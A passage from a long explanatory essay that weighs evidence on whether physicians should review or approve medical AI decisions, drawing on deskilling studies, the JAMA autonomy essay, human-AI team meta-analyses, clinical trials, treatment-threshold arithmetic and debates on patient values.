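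That would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian one is too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI, relative to before, is 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a detection rate of about 23%, a fall of five percentage points, which is close to the six-point fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported for adenomas. Some inexperienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase, and their group had gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced.

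A temporary effect would still matter for oversight. Hospitals rarely remove software their staff are used to, so physicians usually work as they did in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, with AI for some patients and without it for others. If their attention weakens under those conditions, it weakens while they are supposed to be checking the machine.

Neither colonoscopy study included anyone who had used AI since they started learning the procedure. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations before they joined. A trainee who has always had the software has no unaided skill to lose and may never acquire any. Clauser has called for particular care with residents and young radiologists for a similar reason. Hospitals will eventually ask these trainees to notice what the software has missed.

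## Should the more accurate assessor decide alone?

Clinicians miss many of a model's errors, and most proposals try to help them catch more. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, answers that it probably will, and suggests that for some tasks clinicians' checking will make care worse. Four people wrote it: Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Vinod Khosla, an investor; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an online clinic.

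### The argument against physician approval

As an argument about who should decide, it has four steps:

1. AI alone already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, and its lead will grow.
2. When AI alone is consistently better at a task than a human alone, it is also better than the two together.
3. Hospitals and physicians owe patients the best care available.
4. So they should not make a physician's approval a condition of care for those tasks.

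The paper's conclusion forecasts that superior autonomous AI will be ready for use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030." Turning that forecast into a policy on approval requires the moral premise about what patients are owed.

The five tasks are taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence. In 159 consultations with simulated patients, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the human physicians. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they tried. In a 2023 randomised trial with real patients who had type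 2 diabetes, those whose insulin a voice-based AI adjusted reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those under standard care.

The argument that a physician would make a better system worse rests on two problems, deskilling and algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

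They also list substantial caveats. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, and a few recent studies still found physicians as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. Language models remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail, and surgery and childbirth require hands-on care. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that they exempt radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

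Two of the four stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check their evidence closely, though it hardly explains the belief. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla was asking whether patients need doctors or algorithms in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed, and Emanuel spent much of that decade telling him the idea was nonsense.

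### Meehl and the broken leg

The dispute is older than language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions based on a clinician's judgment with predictions from a fixed formula or table. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a psychosis. In nearly all of them, the statistical method was at least as accurate as the clinicians. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a small minority.

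Meehl also described when a clinician should ignore the formula. Suppose it predicts, from a man's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should predict that he won't. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Nevada was the same kind of evidence.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in Science in 1989 that when clinicians may depart from a statistical prediction, they find too many "broken leg" exceptions, and their departures make the prediction worse more often than they improve it. Emanuel and his co-authors make nearly the same claim. But AMIE does more than the formulas in many of the studies Meehl collected, which only combined observations a person had gathered. AMIE also takes the history.

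### When a second look lowers accuracy

Suppose a model is right about a share *a* of patients and a clinician reviews every output. She corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The right outputs that survive her review make up *a*(1 − *f*) of all patients, and the errors she corrects make up (1 − *a*)*c*. Adding them gives

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

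Take a clinician who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of correct outputs. For 10,000 patients, her review has these effects:

| Model's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 85.6% |
| 95% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 94.15% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 4 | 300 | 96.9% |

The clinician's skill is the same in every row. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she might wrongly change, so her review eventually lowers accuracy instead of raising it. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, so *a* must be below *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*). For this clinician, the limit is about 93%.

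Emanuel uses the last row's figure in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic supports him. Of 10,000 outputs, a physician who caught all ten errors would still do net harm if she overturned more than ten of the 9,990 correct ones.

But *c* and *f* depend on how people work, and a hospital can change them. Automation bias lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. A clinician who overrides only when she has a fact the model lacked, as Hart did, will correct few errors but overturn almost no correct outputs. If she corrects 10% of errors and overturns one correct output in 1,000, she improves any model that is less than 99% accurate. With a 95% accurate model, she would do better than the more active reviewer in the table, although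 she catches a quarter as many errors. So a hospital that wants useful oversight of a good model should probably care more about what its clinicians know when they disagree with it than about how often they disagree.

### Some errors are worse than others

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm it does. With the 95% model, the clinician in the table corrected 200 errors and introduced 285, so her review made the team less accurate. Suppose the corrected errors were mostly drug orders that would have injured someone, and the new ones were mostly unnecessary repeat blood tests. If an average corrected error would have done five times as much harm as an average new one, her review prevented 1,000 units of harm and caused 285. Her review reduces total harm to patients whenever the corrected errors are, on average, more than 285 ÷ 200, or about 1.4, times as harmful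 as the new ones.

The severity of a missed diagnosis can also count against oversight. Of the hypothetical hospital's 135 sepsis alerts, 95 were false. A nurse who dismisses 40% of the false alerts and 3% of the true ones spares 38 patients needless treatment and leaves, on average, 1.2 septic patients untreated. Her dismissals do more harm than good if missing a case of sepsis is more than about 32 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it.

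Researchers have begun to measure the severity of models' errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, reports on NOHARM, a test built from 100 real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists. Across 31 language models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and models with better scores on other medical tests were only moderately safer. A fair comparison would need the same figure for physicians working alone and for physicians reviewing the models' recommendations.

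### Is AI better at the five tasks?

The strongest results for AI come from written cases. Three of the trials that the Nature Medicine comment tabulates measured physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone:

| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about management, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
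| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI alone did best in each trial, though only slightly in the management trial. The trials used six and five cases, which is very few. Prasad, an oncologist who finds the JAMA thesis plausible, calls the essay "foundationally weak" and criticizes how much it relies on those six vignettes. The physicians and the model also started from prepared summaries that already contained the relevant facts, but deciding what belongs in the summary is a large part of the work on a ward.

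Studies closer to practice also found that AI did better than physicians, but by smaller margins. When OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions on 76 real emergency cases, its diagnosis was exact or nearly exact in 67.1%, compared with 55.3% for physicians, though both had only text to work from. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) cites a Cedars-Sinai system whose recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that these were simple complaints in virtual urgent care, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI's confidence was too low to make any recommendation in 21% of cases. Such a system may be very useful, but it still needs physicians to handle those cases.

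Real patients also have to work out how to tell the machine what is wrong with them, whereas the actors in AMIE's consultations had a script. TecnoAndroid reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that patients may struggle to do this, citing a February 2026 study in Nature in which most people failed to communicate effectively with language models.

The JAMA article replies that the models tested are already old, and that many studies used them without any clinical setup. It sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. If models only get better, the article can still cite GPT-4's 92% on six vignettes without being selective, even though that result is also old, because newer models should match past successes but may not repeat past failures. This reasoning works for AI alone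 but not for teams, because physicians are also learning to use these systems. BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced one before.

### Do people make a better system worse?

Medical informatics has a "fundamental theorem" that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. The largest test of that idea, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

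Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by a wide margin (*g* = 0.64), but did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better alone. Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better (*g* = −0.54). This is good evidence for the JAMA paper's claim about hybrids.

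One set of experiments in the analysis helps to explain the difference. An AI classified hotel reviews as real or fake with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and the two together reached 69%. In a task with pictures of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, people alone reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%. By the formula, people in the bird task must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while people in the hotel task must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

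The experiments have limited relevance to hospitals for three reasons. Most were not about medicine, and the participants included students and online workers. The results varied greatly. People and AI also usually did the same task with the same material, so the person could seldom see something the AI could not, such as a catheter. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each in advance. Those three found a small gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

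Teams did better at creating things than at choosing between options. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care, fits that pattern. Healthcare professionals gave high marks for medical validity to an estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by a physician, 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by AI alone.

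For clinical work as a whole, the essay relies on a 2025 review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that physician-AI teams did not outperform medical AI alone. Other accounts of the review are more favorable to teams. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times column by the physician Rajiva Gupta, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, although fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. These findings are compatible, because a team can outperform a hospital's present physicians without outperforming AI alone.

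Newer reviews are no more conclusive. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. The review rated this evidence as highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies. Most reported benefits from teams, but researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

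Some of the failure may come from how the experiments combine people with machines. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of either kind alone. People and AI made different mistakes, so each could make up for the other's. Members of such a group contribute separate answers to a collective decision and nobody has a veto, which avoids much of the damage a single reviewer can do by overturning a correct output. The cases were again text, but the result counts against any general rule that adding a weaker human must make a stronger machine less accurate.

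### Better decisions and the same outcomes

The best evidence from real patients comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool, which used GPT-4o, read their notes as they entered them and automatically offered advice, which they could ignore.

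Among the 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same network, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Yet in the later trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit.

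In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses this trial to argue against the JAMA essay. He says hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff carry out recommended steps, and have learned that doing better on those measures does not always help patients. Most studies of medical AI measure such steps. In Southwick's article, the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly calls AI's superiority unproven without real-world evidence. Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are needed and blames rules on liability, licensing and payment for preventing them.

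The trial doesn't refute the essay, however. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure either way, so there was little room to improve, and the plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The AI's advice also reached patients only through clinicians, so a defender of AI autonomy can argue that the clinicians failed to make good use of it.

Some evidence supports that reply. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians rejected the advice in 232 cases. At most 82 of those rejections could have been correct, so clinicians rejected at least 150 of the 918 sound pieces of advice, or 16%. That is five times the *f* in the worked example. At that rate, review would make a system that was right 92% of the time less accurate,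 even if clinicians caught all its errors.

The comparison is rough, because there is often more than one acceptable plan, so a clinician can reject sound advice without treating the patient wrongly. The clinician had also met the patient. Still, the panel thought the clinicians' response to the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, and it is hard to explain that many by unusual facts that only the clinician knew.

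### Dividing the work in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a third arrangement, in which AI decides how much human attention each case gets. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. For one half, AI sorted the scans into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the readers. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

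Some cancers found by screening would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers is not enough to show that AI improves screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did, but the difference is too uncertain to show that AI was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

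Human-AI teams did much better here than the laboratory studies suggest. The Swedish readers had the same temptation to rely on the AI as the readers in the British eye-tracking experiment, but screening with AI still found a larger share of cancers overall.

The MASAI trial doesn't fully support either side. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial isn't evidence for letting AI decide alone. But for many women, the AI's assessment determined, without anyone's approval, that a second radiologist would not read the scan. The health service reduced human review with no measurable loss. A rule requiring two people to check every scan would have used radiologists' time on scans that didn't need a second reading.

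### What physicians' organisations defend

The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists physicians. In August 2026, the association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that keeps physicians responsible for weighing evidence, risks and the patient's goals. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" and should complement physicians' reasoning, not replace it.

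Whyte's chest pain example supports his argument less than he thinks. Few patients would choose a language model today, but the JAMA article is about what they should choose if the model were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Whyte also argues that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He is right, but this doesn't settle whether a physician should have to approve the test result.

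Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, holds a middle position. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicted that the best care would come from physicians using AI and that AI-only care would be medicine's "economy class." He concedes that a human sometimes makes the AI's results worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he accepts that AI will learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many physicians thought only they could do. He disagrees with Emanuel about the rest of what physicians do in a consultation, such as breaking bad news, which he expects patients to keep valuing.

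Wachter compares physicians to doormen. People once expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. The comparison is a good argument that physicians will keep their jobs, but it gives little reason to make them approve every diagnosis, since a building can employ a doorman and still have automatic doors.

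Some patients have no physician to review a machine's assessment. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. If a rule requires a physician's approval and none is available, the patient gets late care or none, so a system less accurate than a good physician could still be an improvement. Gupta fears that India will end up with AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He suggests automating low-risk administration first and extending AI to clinical tasks only after tests on Indian patients.

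### Best on average and best for this patient

A system can be more accurate overall and still be worse for some of the people it assesses. Suppose a model is right about 96% of 9,000 typical patients, but only 70% of another 1,000 who have something unusual, like the leukaemia of Melissa Beebe's patient. Physicians are right about 90% of the first group and 85% of the second. The model is more accurate overall, by 93.4% to 89.5%, so a hospital that replaced its physicians with it would make 390 fewer errors in total. But it would make 150 more among the unusual patients, who would have good reason to object that physicians would have served them better.

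Adding the reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of correct outputs does not solve this if she reviews everybody:

| Who reviews | Correct, usual patients | Correct, unusual patients | Total of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8,640 | 700 | 9,340 |
| Clinician, all patients | 8,525 | 799 | 9,324 |
| Clinician, unusual patients only | 8,640 | 799 | 9,439 |

Researchers who compared the top two rows in a trial would conclude that oversight makes care slightly worse. Overseeing only the unusual tenth of patients is better than either policy, and letting physicians assess that tenth without the model would be better still, at 9,490. To do this, the hospital has to know which patients are unusual, and it can't learn that from an average accuracy figure. These patients' problem may also be new, and then only someone who looks at them will discover it.

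Patients are owed the best care, but that doesn't support a single rule about whether physicians must approve AI decisions. If AI proves better at managing insulin in uncomplicated diabetes, physicians should probably stop signing each dose. According to Gupta, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a system called UpDoc in 2025 that already works much like this. Clinicians don't approve each decision, but they still control the system by setting its targets and limits. Within those, it tells patients how much insulin to take, and it can also withhold advice or send them for help.

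Even a perfect diagnosis doesn't determine the treatment. The JAMA paper counts prescribing among the tasks AI does well, as measured by agreement with guidelines. But guidelines usually address one disease at a time, and an 80-year-old may have four, treated with drugs that interact. In *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. Gupta objects that a system can be right about what a patient has even when it has no information on whether she can afford the treatment, can tolerate it or even wants it.

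## The patient's values and say in the decision

A model can estimate that a man has a 15% chance of aggressive prostate cancer, but whether he should have a biopsy also depends on how bad a needless biopsy would be for him and how much he would gain from finding a cancer early. Two men with the same risk can reasonably make different choices.

### When a risk is high enough to treat

Call the benefit of treating someone who needs it *B*, and the harm of treating someone who doesn't *H*. "Treating" here includes tests such as a biopsy. If the patient's risk is *p*, treatment brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*. On average it does more good than harm if *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

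treat if *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so nobody has to say how bad a biopsy is in absolute terms.

Suppose two men each have a 15% risk of cancer. One has young children and values finding a cancer early nine times as much as avoiding a needless biopsy. The other is older and dreads invasive procedures, and his ratio is only three to one.

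| | Father of young children | Older man |
|---|---|---|
| *H* to *B* | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Treatment threshold | 10% | 25% |
| Expected benefit at 15% risk | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Expected harm at 15% risk | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Better choice | Biopsy | No biopsy |

A hospital that applies one threshold to everybody has to override one of the two men. If the threshold is below 15%, the older man gets a biopsy that is wrong for him, and if it is above 15%, the father goes without one he should have. The two men would agree at a risk of 5% or 40%, so a single threshold is a problem only for patients whose risk falls in the range where people's own thresholds differ. A hospital could work out roughly where that range lies and have clinicians ask patients in that range what they prefer.

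Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, express the same rule as odds. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats missing such a cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They think no doctor or patient could reasonably demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy, so by their standard the older man's 25% threshold would be too high. Preferences vary, but not every preference is sensible, and a clinician may have good reason to question one.

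Vickers and his co-authors treat the preference as the doctor's, though they say that talking with the patient often influences it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* instead starts from a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The mathematics is the same, but using the patient's preference seems ethically better because he has to live with the result.

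The threshold also depends on medical facts that the risk score doesn't contain. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug's benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, they would be equal at 5%. A high risk is therefore not enough to justify treatment, since the treatment may do little to reduce it.

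The rule also assumes that the predicted percentage is accurate. If a developer divided every prediction by ten, the model would still rank patients equally well, so its area under the curve would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

Hospitals weigh these harms and benefits whenever they set an alert threshold. When the hypothetical hospital lowered its sepsis threshold, it gained 5 true alerts and 95 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a true alert does over 19 times as much good as a false alert does harm. The hospital should know what ratio it has chosen, even though it has to guess what most patients would want because a septic patient may be too ill to give an opinion.

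### The target also carries values

Developers make another value judgement when they choose what a model should predict. The best-known case is a commercial model that American health systems used to select patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The programmes were for people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. Cost is easy to find in records, and care for sick people usually costs more.

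Black patients had lower healthcare costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the model, which predicted costs, gave them lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted costs well for both groups, so checking those predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the disparity.

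The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in a national dataset. Together they tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the model, demanding that the company either show the model was not discriminatory or stop using it.

The new target was much fairer, but it was still a choice. A count of chronic illnesses measures how sick patients are, and the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse's phone calls would help most.

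A target can also be accurate and fair but still leave out what a patient cares about. Death within a year of an operation is easy to record, but a patient may mainly want to know whether she will be able to live at home. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on decision-support systems, argues that a system can get all the facts right and still steer users towards values that are not their own.

### What shared decision-making asks for

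In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, combining medical evidence with what matters to the patient. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* breaks this into steps: recognising that there is a decision to make, comparing the reasonable options, discussing the consequences that matter and agreeing on a plan. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, places the ideal between two extremes, one where the clinician decides for the patient's own good and one where the clinician supplies the facts and leaves the patient to choose alone.

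A risk score can interfere at any of these steps. If an alert starts a protocol, people may not notice that there was a decision to make. If a committee uses the score to decide who is suitable for surgery, a patient it rejects may never hear that surgery was an option. She can't object to a choice she doesn't know about, and her doctor may believe they discussed everything.

Patients can also lose their say because of how a clinician presents the risk. "You are too high-risk for surgery" sounds like a medical fact. If the clinician instead says, "About 20 in 100 patients like you die within a year of this operation," the patient can more easily reply that she would take that chance, especially if the clinician also says what will probably happen without the operation.

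What the patient says may also count for less if the software has no field for it. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the doctor-patient relationship* (Mittelstadt, 2021), a report for the Council of Europe, warns that AI may encourage doctors and patients to discuss health only in measurable terms. The missing information can be medical too. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI-Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that advises against a surgical approach because of general trends, without accounting for the patient's earlier operations or what the surgeon finds during the current one.

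### A simulation with bowel cancer teams

Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, studied the use of a risk model in meetings where specialists decide which treatment to recommend. Teams at four hospitals each held four mock meetings and discussed six real past cases at every meeting. In half of the meetings they had the output of AID-SURG, a model that predicts the risk of death within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery. It sorts patients into four risk groups, and patients in the highest, group D, have a predicted risk above 15%.

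In interviews afterwards, some clinicians feared that group D patients would not be offered operations they would be offered today. One expected "surgical undertreatment" because team members would worry too much. Another thought people who used the model every day would gradually stop questioning it.

One woman in group D had a tumour that bled so much that she needed repeated transfusions. She was anaemic and frail, and many of the team doubted whether they should operate. Most of them reconsidered after a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Her anaemia raised her predicted risk, but the model did not take into account that the tumour was causing the anaemia and that surgery could cure it. Removing the tumour might help her both live longer and feel better.

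A colleague recalled that this happened in the team's first simulation, which by the study's design did not include the model. If the colleague is right, the clinicians had put her in group D themselves. A high-risk label can apparently discourage surgery whether a machine or a person assigns it.

Clinicians in the study feared undertreatment, but the study doesn't show that the model caused any. Only 12 clinicians gave interviews, and they tended to be those most interested in the tool. All four teams recommended the same bowel operation for one group D patient. For another, three teams planned to talk with the patient about the risks and the patient's wishes before deciding on surgery. The fourth team, which had the model's output, just named the operation. One case can't show that the model caused this difference, but it does show that a patient's say can depend on which team discusses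 the case.

This variation is also the best argument for the model. The clinicians thought the model's main advantage was that decisions would depend less on which clinician a patient happened to see. One described colleagues who become emotional about a patient and promise more than they can deliver. Another thought that showing patients their own risk would make it easier to discuss whether to operate at all. In earlier clinical use, AID-SURG had matched patients to extra preparation before surgery. Complications fell, and the patients at highest risk benefited most. A hospital can therefore use the same high score to give a patient more help or to decide against operating on her.

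### Systems that adapt to the patient's values

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall discussed IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival and showed doctors the list in green, amber and red. She argued that the ranking put length of life first for every patient, although some people would give up months of life to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy. The ranking also looked like a scientific result, so doctor and patient might not realise that it contained a value judgement.

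She argues that discussing the list with the patient afterwards comes too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking itself. She calls for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank the options according to each patient's own goals. The two men with a 15% risk would tell such a system how they weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer, and it would then recommend a biopsy to only one of them.

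The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci responded that McDougall confuses advice with decisions, because a ranked list is advice and the doctor and patient can still decide as they like. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits this debate. Hatherley makes a point similar to Di Nucci's. A textbook that recommends strict control of blood sugar also puts that goal ahead of avoiding dangerously low blood sugar, and nobody thinks the textbook violates a patient's autonomy. He adds that the doctor must know which values a system contains and discuss the options responsibly.

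That condition is hard to meet. Watson's values were mostly implicit. In Pesapane's study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. If experts do this, a frightened patient will probably find it difficult to set aside a green label.

Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranking for a different reason. A patient given an unordered list may compare treatment B with C, then B with A, then B with D, asking the oncologist about each pair until she is exhausted. An ordered list leaves her enough energy to think about what she wants. This is a good argument for giving patients a ranking, but it doesn't favour Watson's ranking over an equally short one that takes the patient's goals into account.

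A more serious difficulty for McDougall is that few patients know whether a missed cancer is three or nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and their answers may change with the wording of the question or as their illness progresses. A value-flexible system could then make a guess look more precise than it is. It would probably work better if it showed the patient how the recommendation changes across a plausible range of answers, and left her to discuss close cases with her doctor.

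Used in this way, AI could give patients more say than they have now, since many doctors never ask about their goals. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that designers have to state what an AI system should achieve, which makes explicit the values that doctors otherwise leave unspoken. Patients would find a doctor's unstated risk threshold at least as hard to discover as a hospital's.

A randomised trial by Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues, published in JAMA Network Open in 2021, supports this view. In the trial, 129 patients with knee osteoarthritis received either educational material or a decision aid that also asked about their preferences and used machine learning to estimate how much a knee replacement would help them. Patients with the decision aid made better-informed decisions that fitted their preferences more closely, and felt more involved. The aid did more than make predictions,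 so the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a review of 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients. The publications were too varied to combine into one estimate, and it concludes that the evidence justifies only "cautious interest".

### When nobody can explain the score

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think the conflict would remain even if the system's values were well chosen. They assume that AI will eventually be more accurate and better informed than doctors. A doctor would then have a duty to follow it, other things being equal, just as a general practitioner should accept an expert's reading of a scan. But the best systems are often black boxes, whose workings no human can meaningfully understand. A doctor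 who follows one can't give the patient the reasons for its conclusion, so the two can't really deliberate together.

One objection is that medicine has always been opaque, since doctors act on intuition and prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Bjerring and Busch reply that the opacity of AI often differs from the ordinary kind. One plausible difference is that when a general practitioner defers to a radiologist, the patient can still ask the radiologist questions.

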